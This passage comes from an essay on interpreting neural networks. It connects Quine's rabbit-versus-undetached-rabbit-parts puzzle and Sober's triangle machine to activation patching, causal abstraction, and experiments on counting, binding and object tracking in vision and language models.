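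The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These are toy networks, and nobody can search a large language model in the same way.

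The number of possible explanations also depends on how flexible an alignment may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if alignments can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. Their proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that for any output, every layer has some activations that would produce it. These assumptions suggest that the result holds because a sufficiently complicated alignment can carry out the algorithm's computation itself, by identifying both inputs from their activations and then supplying activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts.

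Their experiments show that this can happen in practice, even in networks that can't do the task. The task for a language model is to name the recipient after a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. With flexible alignments, networks with random weights reached an interchange accuracy of 100%. But the alignments failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so testing on new inputs can expose some bad alignments. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses which alignments researchers should allow, a question the definition leaves open.

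Many researchers allow only linear alignments, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that this does not remove the problem. They imagine a language model with an extra neuron that registers whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's output. A second direction in the model's activity controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

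With some illustrative numbers, the patching formula for a single direction shows how the two can combine. Let the new neuron be −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and let the verb direction be −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so their activations are h = (−2, −1) and h* = (2, −1). The experimenter copies only the component along the diagonal v = (1/√2, 1/√2):

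h + ((h* − h)·v)v = (−2, −1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1).

The verb direction has moved from −1 to 1, so the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "the man". The model never uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", but the patch makes it look as if it does. The patch turns a difference that doesn't affect the model's choice of verb into a change that does. The researchers call the result a *parasite feature*.

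They found a likely case in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model from Meta, when they looked for the "carry" variable in two-digit addition. They could not find a good alignment with a simple rotation, but they did with a slightly more flexible linear map, and patching it changed the tens digit as the algorithm predicted. When they removed the two directions it used, accuracy on ordinary addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently relied little on them. They acknowledge that the rest of the model may have compensated. Still, the example shows why an experimenter should check whether a direction matters when nobody is patching it.

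These results concern which algorithm a network uses and where, and better tests can often help answer both questions. But better tests would not distinguish rabbits from their undetached parts, even if a network had only one valid circuit, algorithm and alignment. The formula for interchange accuracy contains the values of the variable V but not its name. "A rabbit is present" and "an undetached rabbit part is present" have the same value on every input, so a researcher can replace one with the other throughout the algorithm, which changes the content assigned to V but not the algorithm or the score.

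### When different explanations are really the same

Some of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted may differ less than they appear to. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this for circuits in five Pythia language models. After reading A B C D, some unrelated tokens, and then A B C again, the models had to predict D by copying it from earlier in the sequence. The researchers ran an automatic circuit search several times, separately for common and rare words, and obtained 75 circuits.

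The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but so did circuits from repeated searches on the same kind of word. Connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In models with more than 70 million parameters, a core shared by most circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between common and rare words also indicated that the models processed both in the same way. The researchers concluded that the search had found different versions of one mechanism.

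To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. Ablations showed that six of these networks used different parts for the two rules, and the method correctly distinguished them. In a smaller test on subject–verb agreement, again with common and rare words, they found the same pattern in all five Pythia models. The researchers did not look for differences between features inside the same part of a model. They tested whether circuits found with different inputs do the same computation, but not whether several algorithms fit one network, so their results do not explain away the different algorithms that Méloux and colleagues found for XOR.

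Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, address algorithms more directly. They count two interpretations as equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other. This lets them test whether two networks work the same way without first describing how either works. For each network, they make variants by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They check whether the network's activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. Their score is near 0 if the network's own variants are always more similar, and near 1 if there is no consistent difference.

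They tested this on networks they had built to check whether a list contained each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list first, and two relied on counting. The average score was 0.43 between sorting designs and 0.01 between a sorting design and a counting one. When the task was to name who receives something, the average scores within the Pythia and GPT-2 families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between the families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families. These results suggest that researchers can tell some algorithms apart, even when each has many possible circuits.

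However, Sun and Toneva's definition does not distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, a consequence they do not discuss. Suppose an algorithm has a variable for whether a rabbit is present, and we rename that variable "an undetached rabbit part is present". The values and the computation stay the same, so any network that implements the first version also implements the second, and the definition counts them as one interpretation. That is sensible for studying how a network computes its answers, but it gives no reason to prefer either name when the question is what the network's states represent.

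## A machine that tells triangles from three-sided figures

An intervention can't detect the renaming of a variable, but it can sometimes detect a difference in how a system would compute two contents that always occur together. The best-known example is "triangular" and "trilateral", which apply to the same figures because a polygon has as many angles as sides. *Why Logically Equivalent Predicates May Pick out Different Properties* (Sober, 1982) describes a machine that seems to respond to one of these properties and not the other.

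### Opening the machine

The machine sorts pieces of wire with two detectors, one after the other. The *closure detector* passes on a wire only if it forms a single closed figure with straight sides. The *angle detector* then releases only the wires with exactly three angles. A triangular wire gets through both. A square one gets through the closure detector, but the angle detector stops it.

Someone who only fed wires into the front could never learn that the machine counts angles. Every wire that reaches the angle detector is a closed figure with straight sides, so it has as many sides as angles. If an engineer replaced the angle detector with one that counted sides, the machine would release the same wires.

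But she could open the machine and place a wire directly in the angle detector. Marshall (2022), in *The Dual Detector Argument against the Modal Theory*, points out that an open wire with four sides, such as one shaped like a W, would get through because it has three angles. If she bent the W until its ends met, it would still have four sides, but the detector would stop it because it would have a fourth angle. Three separate pieces of wire with one bend each would also get through, although they have six sides between them. So the detector responds to the number of angles, not sides.

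Sober concluded that being triangular and being trilateral are two properties, even though nothing could have one without the other. He argued that when a triangular wire comes out of the machine, it comes out because it is triangular and not because it is trilateral. A single property can't both cause something and fail to cause it.

### The same test in a small network

A neural network can have the same structure. Let g be a unit that is 1 for a single closed figure with straight sides and 0 for anything else. Let c be a unit whose activation is the number of corners, and e one whose activation is the number of edges. ReLU, a function that many real networks use, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The *corner network* has the output

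y = ReLU(g − ReLU(c − 3) − ReLU(3 − c)).

The two inner terms add up to the distance between c and 3, so y is 1 for a closed figure with three corners and 0 for everything else. The *edge network* has the same three units, but its formula uses e instead of c. In each network, the count that y doesn't depend on might still be used for something else.

| Wire | Intervention | g | c | e | Corner network | Edge network |
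|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| triangle | none | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| square | none | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| W | none | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| N | none | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| triangle | set c to 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| triangle | set e to 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| W | set g to 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| N | set g to 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Without interventions, the two networks give the same output for every possible wire. If the figure is closed, c equals e, and if it is open, g is 0, which makes the output 0. Quine's linguist therefore couldn't tell the networks apart by questioning them. An experimenter can do so by setting c to 4 while each network processes a triangle, because the corner network's output falls to 0 and the edge network's stays at 1. Setting g to 1 for the W is equivalent to placing the wire directly in Sober's angle detector.

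Instead of inventing these values, she could use activation patching to copy c from a run on a square into a run on a triangle. The two shapes differ in both counts, but she copies only c.

A network could also use both counts, for example by comparing their average with 3. Setting either count to 4 on a triangle would then raise the average to 3.5 and lower the output to 0.5, so the experiment would give her no reason to prefer "triangular" to "trilateral" as a description of how the network sorts wires.

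These interventions show which unit drives the output, but not what that unit counts. On closed figures, c and e are always equal, so someone could swap the names "corner unit" and "edge unit" without contradicting the activations. The experimenter needs open figures such as the W to tell which is which, because there one unit reads 3 and the other 4. The result therefore depends on ordinary inputs as well as interventions, even though no input separates triangular figures from trilateral ones.

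She must also be able to change one count without the other. An SAE trained only on closed figures would probably merge the two units into one feature, and strengthening that feature could move a triangle's activations from (3, 3) to (4, 4). Both networks would then output 0. Here she could avoid the problem by setting the units individually, but in a large model she may not know which units or directions to separate.

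### Marshall's objections

Sober's target was the *modal theory* of properties, according to which properties are identical if they are necessarily true of the same things. Marshall argues that the machine does not refute it. He first argues that Sober's description leaves out the time. Suppose the wire is in the closure detector at t₁ and in the angle detector at t₂, and comes out at t₃. The wire's having three angles at t₂ causes its release. By then it makes no difference that the wire is also closed, just as it would make no difference if it were blue. So being triangular at t₂ is not the cause.

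At t₁, it matters whether the wire is closed, because only a closed wire will reach the angle detector. Its having three angles matters too, because it will normally still have them at t₂. These two facts together cause the release. Marshall objects that this doesn't show that the single fact of the wire's being triangular causes it. On one common principle, if some facts at a given time completely account for an effect, no other fact at that time also causes it, unless two independent processes happen to produce the same effect. The combination of the two facts would then not be a further cause.

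Some philosophers reject this principle, so Marshall also considers what follows without it. Suppose that when two facts jointly cause something, their combination causes it as well. Then the wire's being triangular causes its release. But if the modal theory is true, the wire's being trilateral is the same fact, so it must cause the release too. To deny this, Sober would have to assume that the modal theory is false, which is what he set out to show. A counterfactual test doesn't help him either, because the wire would not have come out if it had not been triangular at t₁, or if it had not been trilateral then.

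Sober might reply that a combination of facts is a cause only if each fact in it contributes. In this machine, the wire's having three sides contributes nothing, so its being trilateral would not be a cause. Marshall answers that this rule conflicts with the modal theory even without the machine. If the modal theory is true, "Suzy throws a rock" states the same fact as "Suzy throws a rock, and she either throws a rock or does not". When the rock breaks a window, the rule would then count the fact that Suzy either threw a rock or did not as a cause of the breakage, which is absurd. Someone who already had good reason to accept the rule could therefore reject the modal theory without Sober's argument.

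Marshall's objections are convincing against Sober's conclusion about properties, but they don't affect the claim about the detector. Marshall describes the angle detector as causally sensitive to whether its input has three angles, not to whether it has three sides. He also thinks both supporters and opponents of the modal theory should deny that the wire's being closed and its having three sides jointly caused the release. Nobody disputes that having three angles and having three sides are different properties, because the W has three angles but not three sides.

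An experimenter studying a network needs only the smaller claim that the corner network's output depends on c and not on e. This holds whether or not being triangular and being trilateral are the same property.

To conclude that the output *represents* figures as triangular, she needs a further premise connecting how a state arises to what it represents. The premise is plausible here, because the network combines closure with three corners, and a triangular figure is by definition a closed straight-sided figure with three corners. But it doesn't hold in general. A mercury thermometer responds to temperature through the length of a column of mercury, yet it indicates the temperature, not the length. Likewise, an engineer who wanted to detect three-sided figures might build a detector that counts corners because corners are easier to find.

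### Changing one thing without the other

Philosophers of causation have debated a closely related problem. On the *interventionist* theory developed by James Woodward, one variable causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second. The theory needs a rule for when two variables are distinct enough to be cause and effect. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward proposes that they must be *independently fixable*, meaning that separate interventions could combine any value of one with any value of the other. Variables can pass this test even if the laws of nature rule out some combinations, but not if logic, mathematics or meaning does. For example, "saying hello" and "saying hello loudly" fail because nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello.

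R (whether a scene contains a rabbit) and P (whether it contains an undetached rabbit part) also fail, because they must always have the same value. "Triangular" and "trilateral" fail for the same reason. The activations of the corner and edge units, c and e, pass because an experimenter can set c to 4 and e to 3, even though no wire could produce that pair, since three straight pieces joined end to end have at most three corners.

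Parthood alone doesn't explain the obstacle for rabbits. Woodward discusses the membrane of a nerve cell, which contains channels that let charged particles through. The channels and the voltage across the membrane affect each other. To study one direction of influence at a time, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a voltage clamp, a device that held the voltage at a level they chose, whatever the channels were doing. Although the channels are parts of the membrane, the voltage across the membrane and the state of a channel are separate variables. An experimenter can set each on its own, which she can't do with R and P.

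Baumgartner argues in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* that necessary connections of this kind are a problem for the interventionist theory. To test whether X causes Y, an experimenter has to change X while holding fixed any other causes of Y that don't lie on the path from X to Y. The test is impossible if X can't change without one of those other causes changing too. Baumgartner's example is a mental state that can't change unless the brain does. If the brain state affects a person's movements, no intervention could show that the mental state affects them as well.

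An intervention that influences its effect along more than one path is *fat-handed*, like a hand too large to press one key at a time. Baumgartner and Gebharter illustrate this in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* with the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists of changes in certain cells, beginning with a release of potassium. A touch causes both the folding and the cell changes, and nothing could make the leaves fold without changing some of the parts involved. But an experimenter can sometimes change a part without changing what the whole plant does.

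Adding a rabbit to a picture of a field is fat-handed because it changes both R and P from 0 to 1. This is worse than the mimosa case in one respect, because neither variable can change without the other.

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies to critics such as Baumgartner that an experimenter need not hold one variable fixed while she changes another that depends on it necessarily. Baetu, in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*, objects that this allows fat-handed interventions, which can't distinguish between rival explanations. The dispute matters for whether mental states have effects, but neither view would help separate rabbits from undetached rabbit parts. On Woodward's view, adding a rabbit to the picture could show that the presence of a rabbit activates a unit in the network, but it would equally show that the presence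 of undetached rabbit parts does. On Baetu's view, it would show neither.

Inside a network, the experimenter can avoid fat-handed interventions by writing a new number into only one unit. If the edge unit took some of its input from the corner unit, changing c would also change e, but she could hold e at its original value while changing c. Like the voltage clamp, this cuts a variable off from its usual causes.

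### Ingredients that can come apart

The triangle experiment works because "triangular" and "trilateral" share one ingredient and differ in another. Let K stand for "is a closed figure with straight sides", A for "has three angles" and B for "has three sides". A triangular figure has K and A, and a trilateral figure has K and B. With ◇ for "possibly", and x standing for one or more pieces of wire,

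□∀x(Kx → (Ax ↔ Bx)), but ◇∃x(Ax ∧ ¬Bx).

Anything that has K therefore has A if and only if it has B, but something without K, such as the W, can have A without B. If a system computes its output from separate components for K and A, an experimenter can use figures without K to find out that one component responds to A and not to B. She can then intervene to check that the output depends on that component. The *separable-ingredients condition* requires the system itself to compute its output from components that respond to these ingredients separately. It isn't enough that someone can define the two contents in terms of K, A and B.

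Marshall shows the difference this makes with two further machines that pick out circles. A circle is the only closed plane figure that curves equally at every point, and also the only one whose points are all the same distance from a centre. One machine measures the curvature at each point with a separate detector, then checks whether the readings match. Marshall accepts that the curvatures at these points jointly cause the machine to release a circular wire. An experimenter could change one detector's reading and see the effect.

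The other machine puts a rod inside the figure, fixes one end and extends the other until it touches the wire. It then turns the rod through a full circle, and releases the figure if the rod stays in contact with the wire throughout without pushing it. Marshall finds it as plausible that this machine measures curvature as that it measures distance from a centre, because the rod would fail to complete its turn if either varied. The machine has no separate component that could show which one it measures.

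A trained network might similarly recognise triangles by matching the whole shape, without counting corners or edges. It would then have no corner or edge unit for the experimenter to set, and looking inside it would not give her the evidence she got from the corner network. Whether her method works therefore depends on the network as well as the two contents.

### A rabbit unit made from ears and outlines

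Suppose an image model detects rabbits with a unit r = 2a + b, where a is 1 when the model detects a rabbit's ear and b is 1 when it detects the outline of a rabbit's body. On a picture of an empty field, a, b and r are all 0. If an experimenter sets only a to 1, r rises to 2, and if she sets only b to 1, r rises to 1. She learns that r depends on both ears and outlines, and that ears have twice the weight.

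She has learned something about how the model works that she could not have learned from pictures in which ears and outlines always appeared together. But she still can't tell whether r represents rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. An ear is evidence of both, so on either reading she should expect r to rise when she turns on the ear unit. The larger weight on ears isn't evidence for rabbit parts over rabbits, because an ear may be easier to recognise than a body.

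In the wire example, the W showed that the angle detector responded to an ingredient of "triangular" and not of "trilateral". The nearest equivalent for the ear unit is a picture of a detached ear on a table, which might turn the unit on with no rabbit present. But that picture contains no undetached rabbit part either, so if r turns on, it is wrong on both readings. If the picture shows an ear sticking up out of long grass, r is correct on both readings. The ear unit can be on when neither content is present, but no picture of an ear shows one content without the other.

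The experimenter could look for units that represent something closer to the definitions, such as one for whole animals and another for joined parts of animals. But a scene contains a whole animal if and only if it contains a joined part of one, so she would have the same problem with animals that she had with rabbits.

She could get more evidence about how to label the two features if feature 7,093 of the imagined image model took its input from feature 412 and from a third feature for parts of all kinds. Pictures of bicycles and doors would help her find out what the third feature responded to, because it could be on when no rabbit was there. Suppose she then switched it off while the model processed a picture of a rabbit, and feature 7,093 fell to zero but feature 412 did not change. That would be good evidence that the model used information about parts to compute feature 7,093 but not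 feature 412. It would also be a reason to label feature 7,093 "undetached rabbit parts", if either feature should have that label.

Feature 412 might still represent rabbit stages, since the experiment did not involve time. Feature 7,093 is on for exactly the same pictures as feature 412, so it adds nothing for a model that only has to report whether a picture contains a rabbit, though it might help a model that also had to count paws.

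## Tests of counting, sameness and persistence

Rabbits, undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages always occur together, but they differ in how many there are, which patches of a picture belong to the same item, and how long each lasts. A network that counts animals, outlines them or follows them through a video has to divide the scene into items, and an experimenter can study how it does so.

*Coincident Entities and Question-Begging Predicates* (Berto, 2012) describes a common philosophical view that nouns such as "horse" and "table" determine how to count things, when one thing is the same as another and what changes a thing can survive. Adjectives, on this view, describe things that speakers have already picked out. If so, a state that represents rabbits should help the network count and follow things as rabbits. Quine's linguist could not test this without first translating "same",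 but an experimenter can look for the variable the network uses to group patches or keep count, and change it.

### Four tests and their predictions

Suppose the hypothetical image model can also count, name colours, draw outlines and process video, and that it uses feature 412 in these tasks. An "item" is whatever feature 412 represents. The rabbit in view is white with one brown foot.

| Test | Rabbits | Undetached rabbit parts | Rabbit stages |
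|---|---|---|---|
| How many items does a photograph of one rabbit show? | one | many | one |
| Do an ear patch and a foot patch belong to the same item? | yes | no, except for a larger part that includes both | yes |
| Do two video frames show the same item? | yes | yes, if the same part stays in view | no |
| Is any item brown? | no | yes, the foot | no |

Counting, grouping and colour can therefore separate rabbits from parts, but only the video test separates rabbits from stages.

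For the counting test, the experimenter copies the variable that holds the count from a donor picture into the run on the base picture. The base picture shows one rabbit in full view. One donor shows one rabbit half hidden by a fence, so fewer parts are visible. Another shows two half-hidden rabbits with as many visible parts in total as the rabbit in the base picture. If the variable counts rabbits, copying it from the one-rabbit donor will leave the answer at one, and copying it from the two-rabbit donor will raise the answer to two. If it counts visible parts, the one-rabbit donor will lower the answer and the two-rabbit donor will leave it unchanged. The experimenter must also check that the count depends on feature 412, for example by switching the feature off in the patches that cover one of two rabbits.

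For the grouping test, she changes the part of a patch's activations that the model uses to decide which patches go together. In a picture of two rabbits, she replaces the value for the first rabbit's foot with the value from the second rabbit. The result favours the interpretation "rabbit" if each animal's ear and foot had the same value before the change and the model now draws the foot as part of the second animal.

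In the video test, two rabbits that look alike cross paths. She swaps the values that carry each animal's identity from one frame to the next. If the model's answer to which rabbit ate the carrot changes from the one now on the right to the one on the left, the model was using a value that stays with an animal over time. If it represented only stages, she would expect new values in every frame and nothing that links them.

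For the colour test, she starts with an all-white rabbit and changes the colour variable to brown only at the foot patches. If the model still classifies the item as white, and switches to brown only after she has changed most of the coat, the result favours the view that it represents rabbits. If changing the foot is enough to produce an item classified as brown, the result favours the view that it represents rabbit parts.

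### Evans on "white"

The colour test comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who argued in "Identity and Predication" (1975) that a translation of "gavagai" must also explain phrases that combine the word with others. Suppose the speakers call a mostly white rabbit a "white gavagai" and refuse to call it a "brown gavagai", even though one foot is brown. If "gavagai" applied to undetached rabbit parts and "brown" to brown things, the foot would be a brown gavagai. The speakers' use of these phrases depends on how colour is spread over a whole animal, and the translation should explain why the animal's boundaries matter.

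A defender of the parts translation can also retranslate "brown" so that it applies to parts of brown animals. The foot is then not "brown", because it belongs to a white animal. But speakers also call stones and leaves brown, so the new translation would have to be something like "part of a brown whole", with some account of which whole counts in each case, and for the foot that whole would have to be the rabbit. In *Gavagai again*, Williams (2008) lists Evans's argument among the proposed counterexamples to Quine and notes that other philosophers have suggested ways to patch Quine's claim.

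The argument works less well against rabbit stages, because a stage of a white rabbit is also white. An interpreter would need phrases that describe longer periods, such as "slept all afternoon", which is true of some rabbits but not of any one-second stage.

### Fodor's conjunctions

In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Jerry Fodor proposed another test of how a state combines with others. Brook and Stainton, in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (1997), describe the book as an attempt to reconcile a computational account of thinking with the view that content consists only of causal or lawful relations between states and the world. That view of content has the same trouble with rabbit parts as the causal theories that White criticised. Fodor's solution was to look at which conjunctions a thinker accepts.

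Let G be the state whose content is in dispute, and let E be a state that represents rabbits' ears. The question is whether the thinker accepts

∃x(Gx ∧ Ex),

meaning that some single thing is both G and E. If G represents rabbits, this is false, because no rabbit is an ear. If G represents undetached rabbit parts, it is true whenever a rabbit's ear is in view, because the ear is one of those parts. A thinker who looks at a rabbit, accepts that there is a G and that there is an E, but denies that anything is both, therefore seems to be thinking about rabbits. In a network, an experimenter could turn on both states for the same item and see whether later layers treat the combination as impossible.

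The philosopher Greg Ray argued from three counterexamples that Fodor's proposal cannot succeed. Contents that the test fails to separate are easy to construct. Suppose G represents the front half of a rabbit, still joined to the back. No front half is an ear, so the thinker should reject the conjunction, just as she would if G represented rabbits. Counting also fails to separate the two, since each rabbit has one front half, but the grouping test succeeds because a hind foot does not belong to the front half. However, if G represented everything in a rabbit except its heart, no visible patch could show the difference. It would be strange for a network to represent such a thing, but these tests alone do not rule it out. They are much better evidence against the general content "undetached rabbit part", which applies to ears and feet separately.

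The conjunction test also fails for stages, because an ear stage is part of a rabbit stage but is not itself a rabbit stage. A thinker whose states represented stages would therefore reject the conjunction too. Fodor thought the test would work because a time slice that includes a rabbit normally includes its ear as well. He inferred that the descriptions of time slices, unlike "rabbit" and "rabbit's ear", do not exclude each other. No conjunction with a third term could distinguish "triangular" from "trilateral", because the two apply to the same figures.

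Fodor himself faces a further difficulty because he held that the content of a simple concept depends only on its lawful connection with a property, not on any other concept (Jacob, 2020, *Coping with informational atomism*). If so, the conjunctions a thinker accepts could be evidence of what G represents, but they could not make it represent rabbits. The lawful connection would have to do that, and it was the source of the original problem.

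### Patches of the same object

The experiments closest to the ear-and-foot test use vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into a grid of patches and compute a list of activations for each one. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, asked whether these activations reveal which patches belong together. They used photographs in which people had outlined the objects, and trained probes to predict whether two patches lay on the same object. For patches with activations x and y, the best probe had the form

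σ(xᵀMy + b),

where M is a grid of learned weights and xᵀMy is a weighted sum of products, each of one number from x and one from y.

Products of activations matter here because sameness is a relation between two patches. Suppose one activation is 1 on every patch of one rabbit and −1 on every patch of another. Multiplying the activations of two patches gives 1 if the patches belong to the same rabbit and −1 if they do not. Adding them gives 2 or −2 for the same rabbit and 0 for different rabbits, and a linear probe on the sum cannot score both 2 and −2 above 0.

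The probe was right for 90.2% of pairs on the network DINOv2-Large, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". It scored only 76.3% on a network trained to fill in missing parts of images, so the signal depends on the kind of training. Comparing pairs directly also worked better than first guessing the class of object in each patch. In a test picture with three red cars, two of them identical, the middle layers increasingly distinguished the individual cars, but later layers treated all the cars as one.

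These results come from probes. Li and colleagues also changed the activations that their probe had identified as the grouping signal. When they shuffled this signal among the patches of each picture, and retrained the part of the system that draws regions, the overlap between predicted and true regions fell:

- from 44.14% to 39.20% when the task was to label each region with its class;
- from 35.14% to 28.19% when the task was to separate individual objects.

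The relative loss was about 11% for classes and 20% for individuals, as one would expect if the signal helps the network tell individuals apart. Replacing each patch's signal with the average for its object raised the score for individuals to 37.02%. But this added information from human-drawn outlines, so it is weaker evidence about what the network represented on its own. The shuffle may also have disturbed other information, because the researchers assumed that their probe cleanly separated grouping from other features. They say they have not established a causal link between grouping and performance on later tasks.

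Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal is weaker for patches that are far apart. In one network, the probe's average probability that two patches of the same object belonged together fell, for the largest objects, from 0.74 for neighbouring patches to 0.50 for patches 22 to 32 grid steps apart. A rabbit's ear and foot at opposite corners of a close-up might therefore fail the grouping test even in a network that groups nearby patches well. The probe was also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. If a network treated all the rabbits in view as one item, that would fit Quine's single scattered object, made up of all the world's rabbits, better than it would fit individual rabbits.

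Singal also found that the probe linked a patch on a part, such as a mug's handle, with a patch on the rest of the mug as often as it linked two patches within the whole. This would be surprising if the activations only marked each part as a separate item. But the probe had learned from outlines of whole objects, so it may have missed a second signal that kept handles and mugs apart. Training another probe on outlines of parts would show whether that signal exists. Singal used only probes, and showing which signal the network uses would require an intervention.

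Together, the two studies are good evidence that a network can group the patches of one animal together. This is evidence against a simple part-by-part reading, in which one state stands for the ear, another stands for the foot, and nothing connects them. A critic can still say that the network represents parts and links those that belong to the same rabbit.

### What a count is a count of

Several studies have intervened on networks that count. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer until it counted black shapes without mistakes. A square filled one patch of the image and a rectangle filled three. When a picture had one of each, filling four patches in total, the network output 2, so it was counting shapes rather than filled patches.

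The researchers then removed the rectangle and copied activations from the original picture into a run on the edited one. Copying the rectangle's patches in an early layer changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the middle layers, copying only the square's patch had the same effect, even though both pictures contained the square. The square's activations must therefore have carried some information about the rest of the scene. Activations from a rabbit's ear could likewise carry information about more than the ear.

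Probes would have given a misleading picture of this network. In the final layers, they could read the count from the shapes' patches with over 90% accuracy, but patching there no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, where patching did change the answer, the probes recovered the count poorly.

Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, patched activations in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They used 100 pairs of pictures with different numbers of dots but otherwise the same layout. Before layer 15, copying the activations of all the image patches from one picture to the other could make the model give the first picture's count. In later layers this stopped working, and copying the activations at the last position in the prompt worked instead, most effectively at layer 23. This suggests where to look for a count in similar models. *Getting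 to the Point* (2026) also reports an early stage in which the answer depends on the image patches and a later one in which it does not, including in models trained to point at objects as they count. Pointing alone does not distinguish a rabbit from its parts, but the number of points would help, since a model that pointed once at each animal would be dividing the scene by animals.

There is also evidence that models keep a running count. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, copied the activations of the last few items in one list into the first few places of another. The next item continued the count from the first list. For example, if the activations of the last two items in a list of eight replaced those of the first two items in another list, the third item would carry the number 9 instead of 3. The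 researchers also used an intervention to read these numbers, copying an item's activations into a simple counting question and looking at the model's answer.

The same study shows why researchers need to check what a model is counting. In lists of words, the models relied partly on separators such as commas. Commas usually accompany the fruits in a list but don't have to, so an experimenter can separate the two by changing the punctuation. In images, information about the count was often in the background patches as well as on the objects. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* distinguishes picking out individual objects, representing how many there are, and turning that quantity into a number word. It used linear probes on pictures of Go boards and found that the visual part of the model still represented quantity for counts beyond those in training.

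Dots, Go stones and words in a list do not have parts as distinct as ears and paws. A closer test would show a vision-language model a photograph of one rabbit and ask "How many rabbits?" and "How many ears?". If it answered 1 and 2, the experimenter could copy the activations for "rabbits" into the second question in place of those for "ears". If the second answer then changed from 2 to 1, that would be good evidence that the state for "rabbits" makes the model count whole animals. The test would not separate rabbits from rabbit stages, because a photograph of one rabbit also shows one stage.

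### Attaching a colour to an item

For Evans's test, an experimenter needs to know how a model attaches a colour to a particular thing. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) studied this in Qwen2-VL-7B, using pictures of four shapes, each with its own colour and covering four patches. The model appeared to find the position of the shape named in the question and then look up the colour there.

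The researchers tested this by changing the *keys* of the patches, the numbers that other parts of the network use to find them. They calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions, then added it to one shape's patches and subtracted it from the other's. When asked for the first shape's colour, the model then gave the second's, with a success score of 93% to 99% across pairs of positions. In other pictures, shapes shared colours and the model often confused them. Supplying a clearer representation of position recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

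*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a similar link in text that describes an image. The experiment used two images with a backpack in the same place but the objects' colours exchanged. Swapping the activations for "backpack" between the runs had no effect, but swapping those for the colour words changed the colour the model gave for the backpack. Information about position may also extend beyond the objects. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), swapping the patches of two squares together with strips of background made the model give the wrong colour for the position in the question, which is evidence that the background also carried the squares' order.

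All three studies used interventions, so they show that the models use these links between colours and positions. The studies do not reproduce Evans's case, because a uniformly coloured shape has no brown foot. To reproduce it, an experimenter would need an animal with patches of both colours, and would test whether changing the foot's colour changed the colour the model assigned to the animal.

Position also adds a rival content, the region of space that the rabbit fills. The region contains the ear and the foot, each rabbit fills one region, and a model might look up "white" by finding the region. A video can separate the rabbit from the region, because the rabbit leaves its old region when it moves.

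### From one frame to the next

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested what video models retain about an object that has moved out of sight. They studied V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict hidden parts of videos, by comparing its prediction for a hidden region with two versions of the scene, one with a ball there and one without. In one version of the model, the prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases just after the ball disappeared, but in none 0.27 seconds later. Results were better when the ball had stopped moving before it was hidden, averaging 41%.

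The failure was in the part of the model that makes predictions. The part that encodes the visible video could still represent the ball when it was in view, and kept enough information to show what was inside a closed box. Some trace of the ball survived in the predictions, but too little to decide the comparison. After 3,000 further training steps on scenes with containers, the share of predictions that favoured a ball inside a container rose from 5% to 100%. Another round of training, on ordinary video, made the model predict that a moving ball had stopped where it was last seen. At 0.8 seconds, 77% of its predictions were closest to the version in which the ball had stopped, and 18% to one in which it had kept moving.

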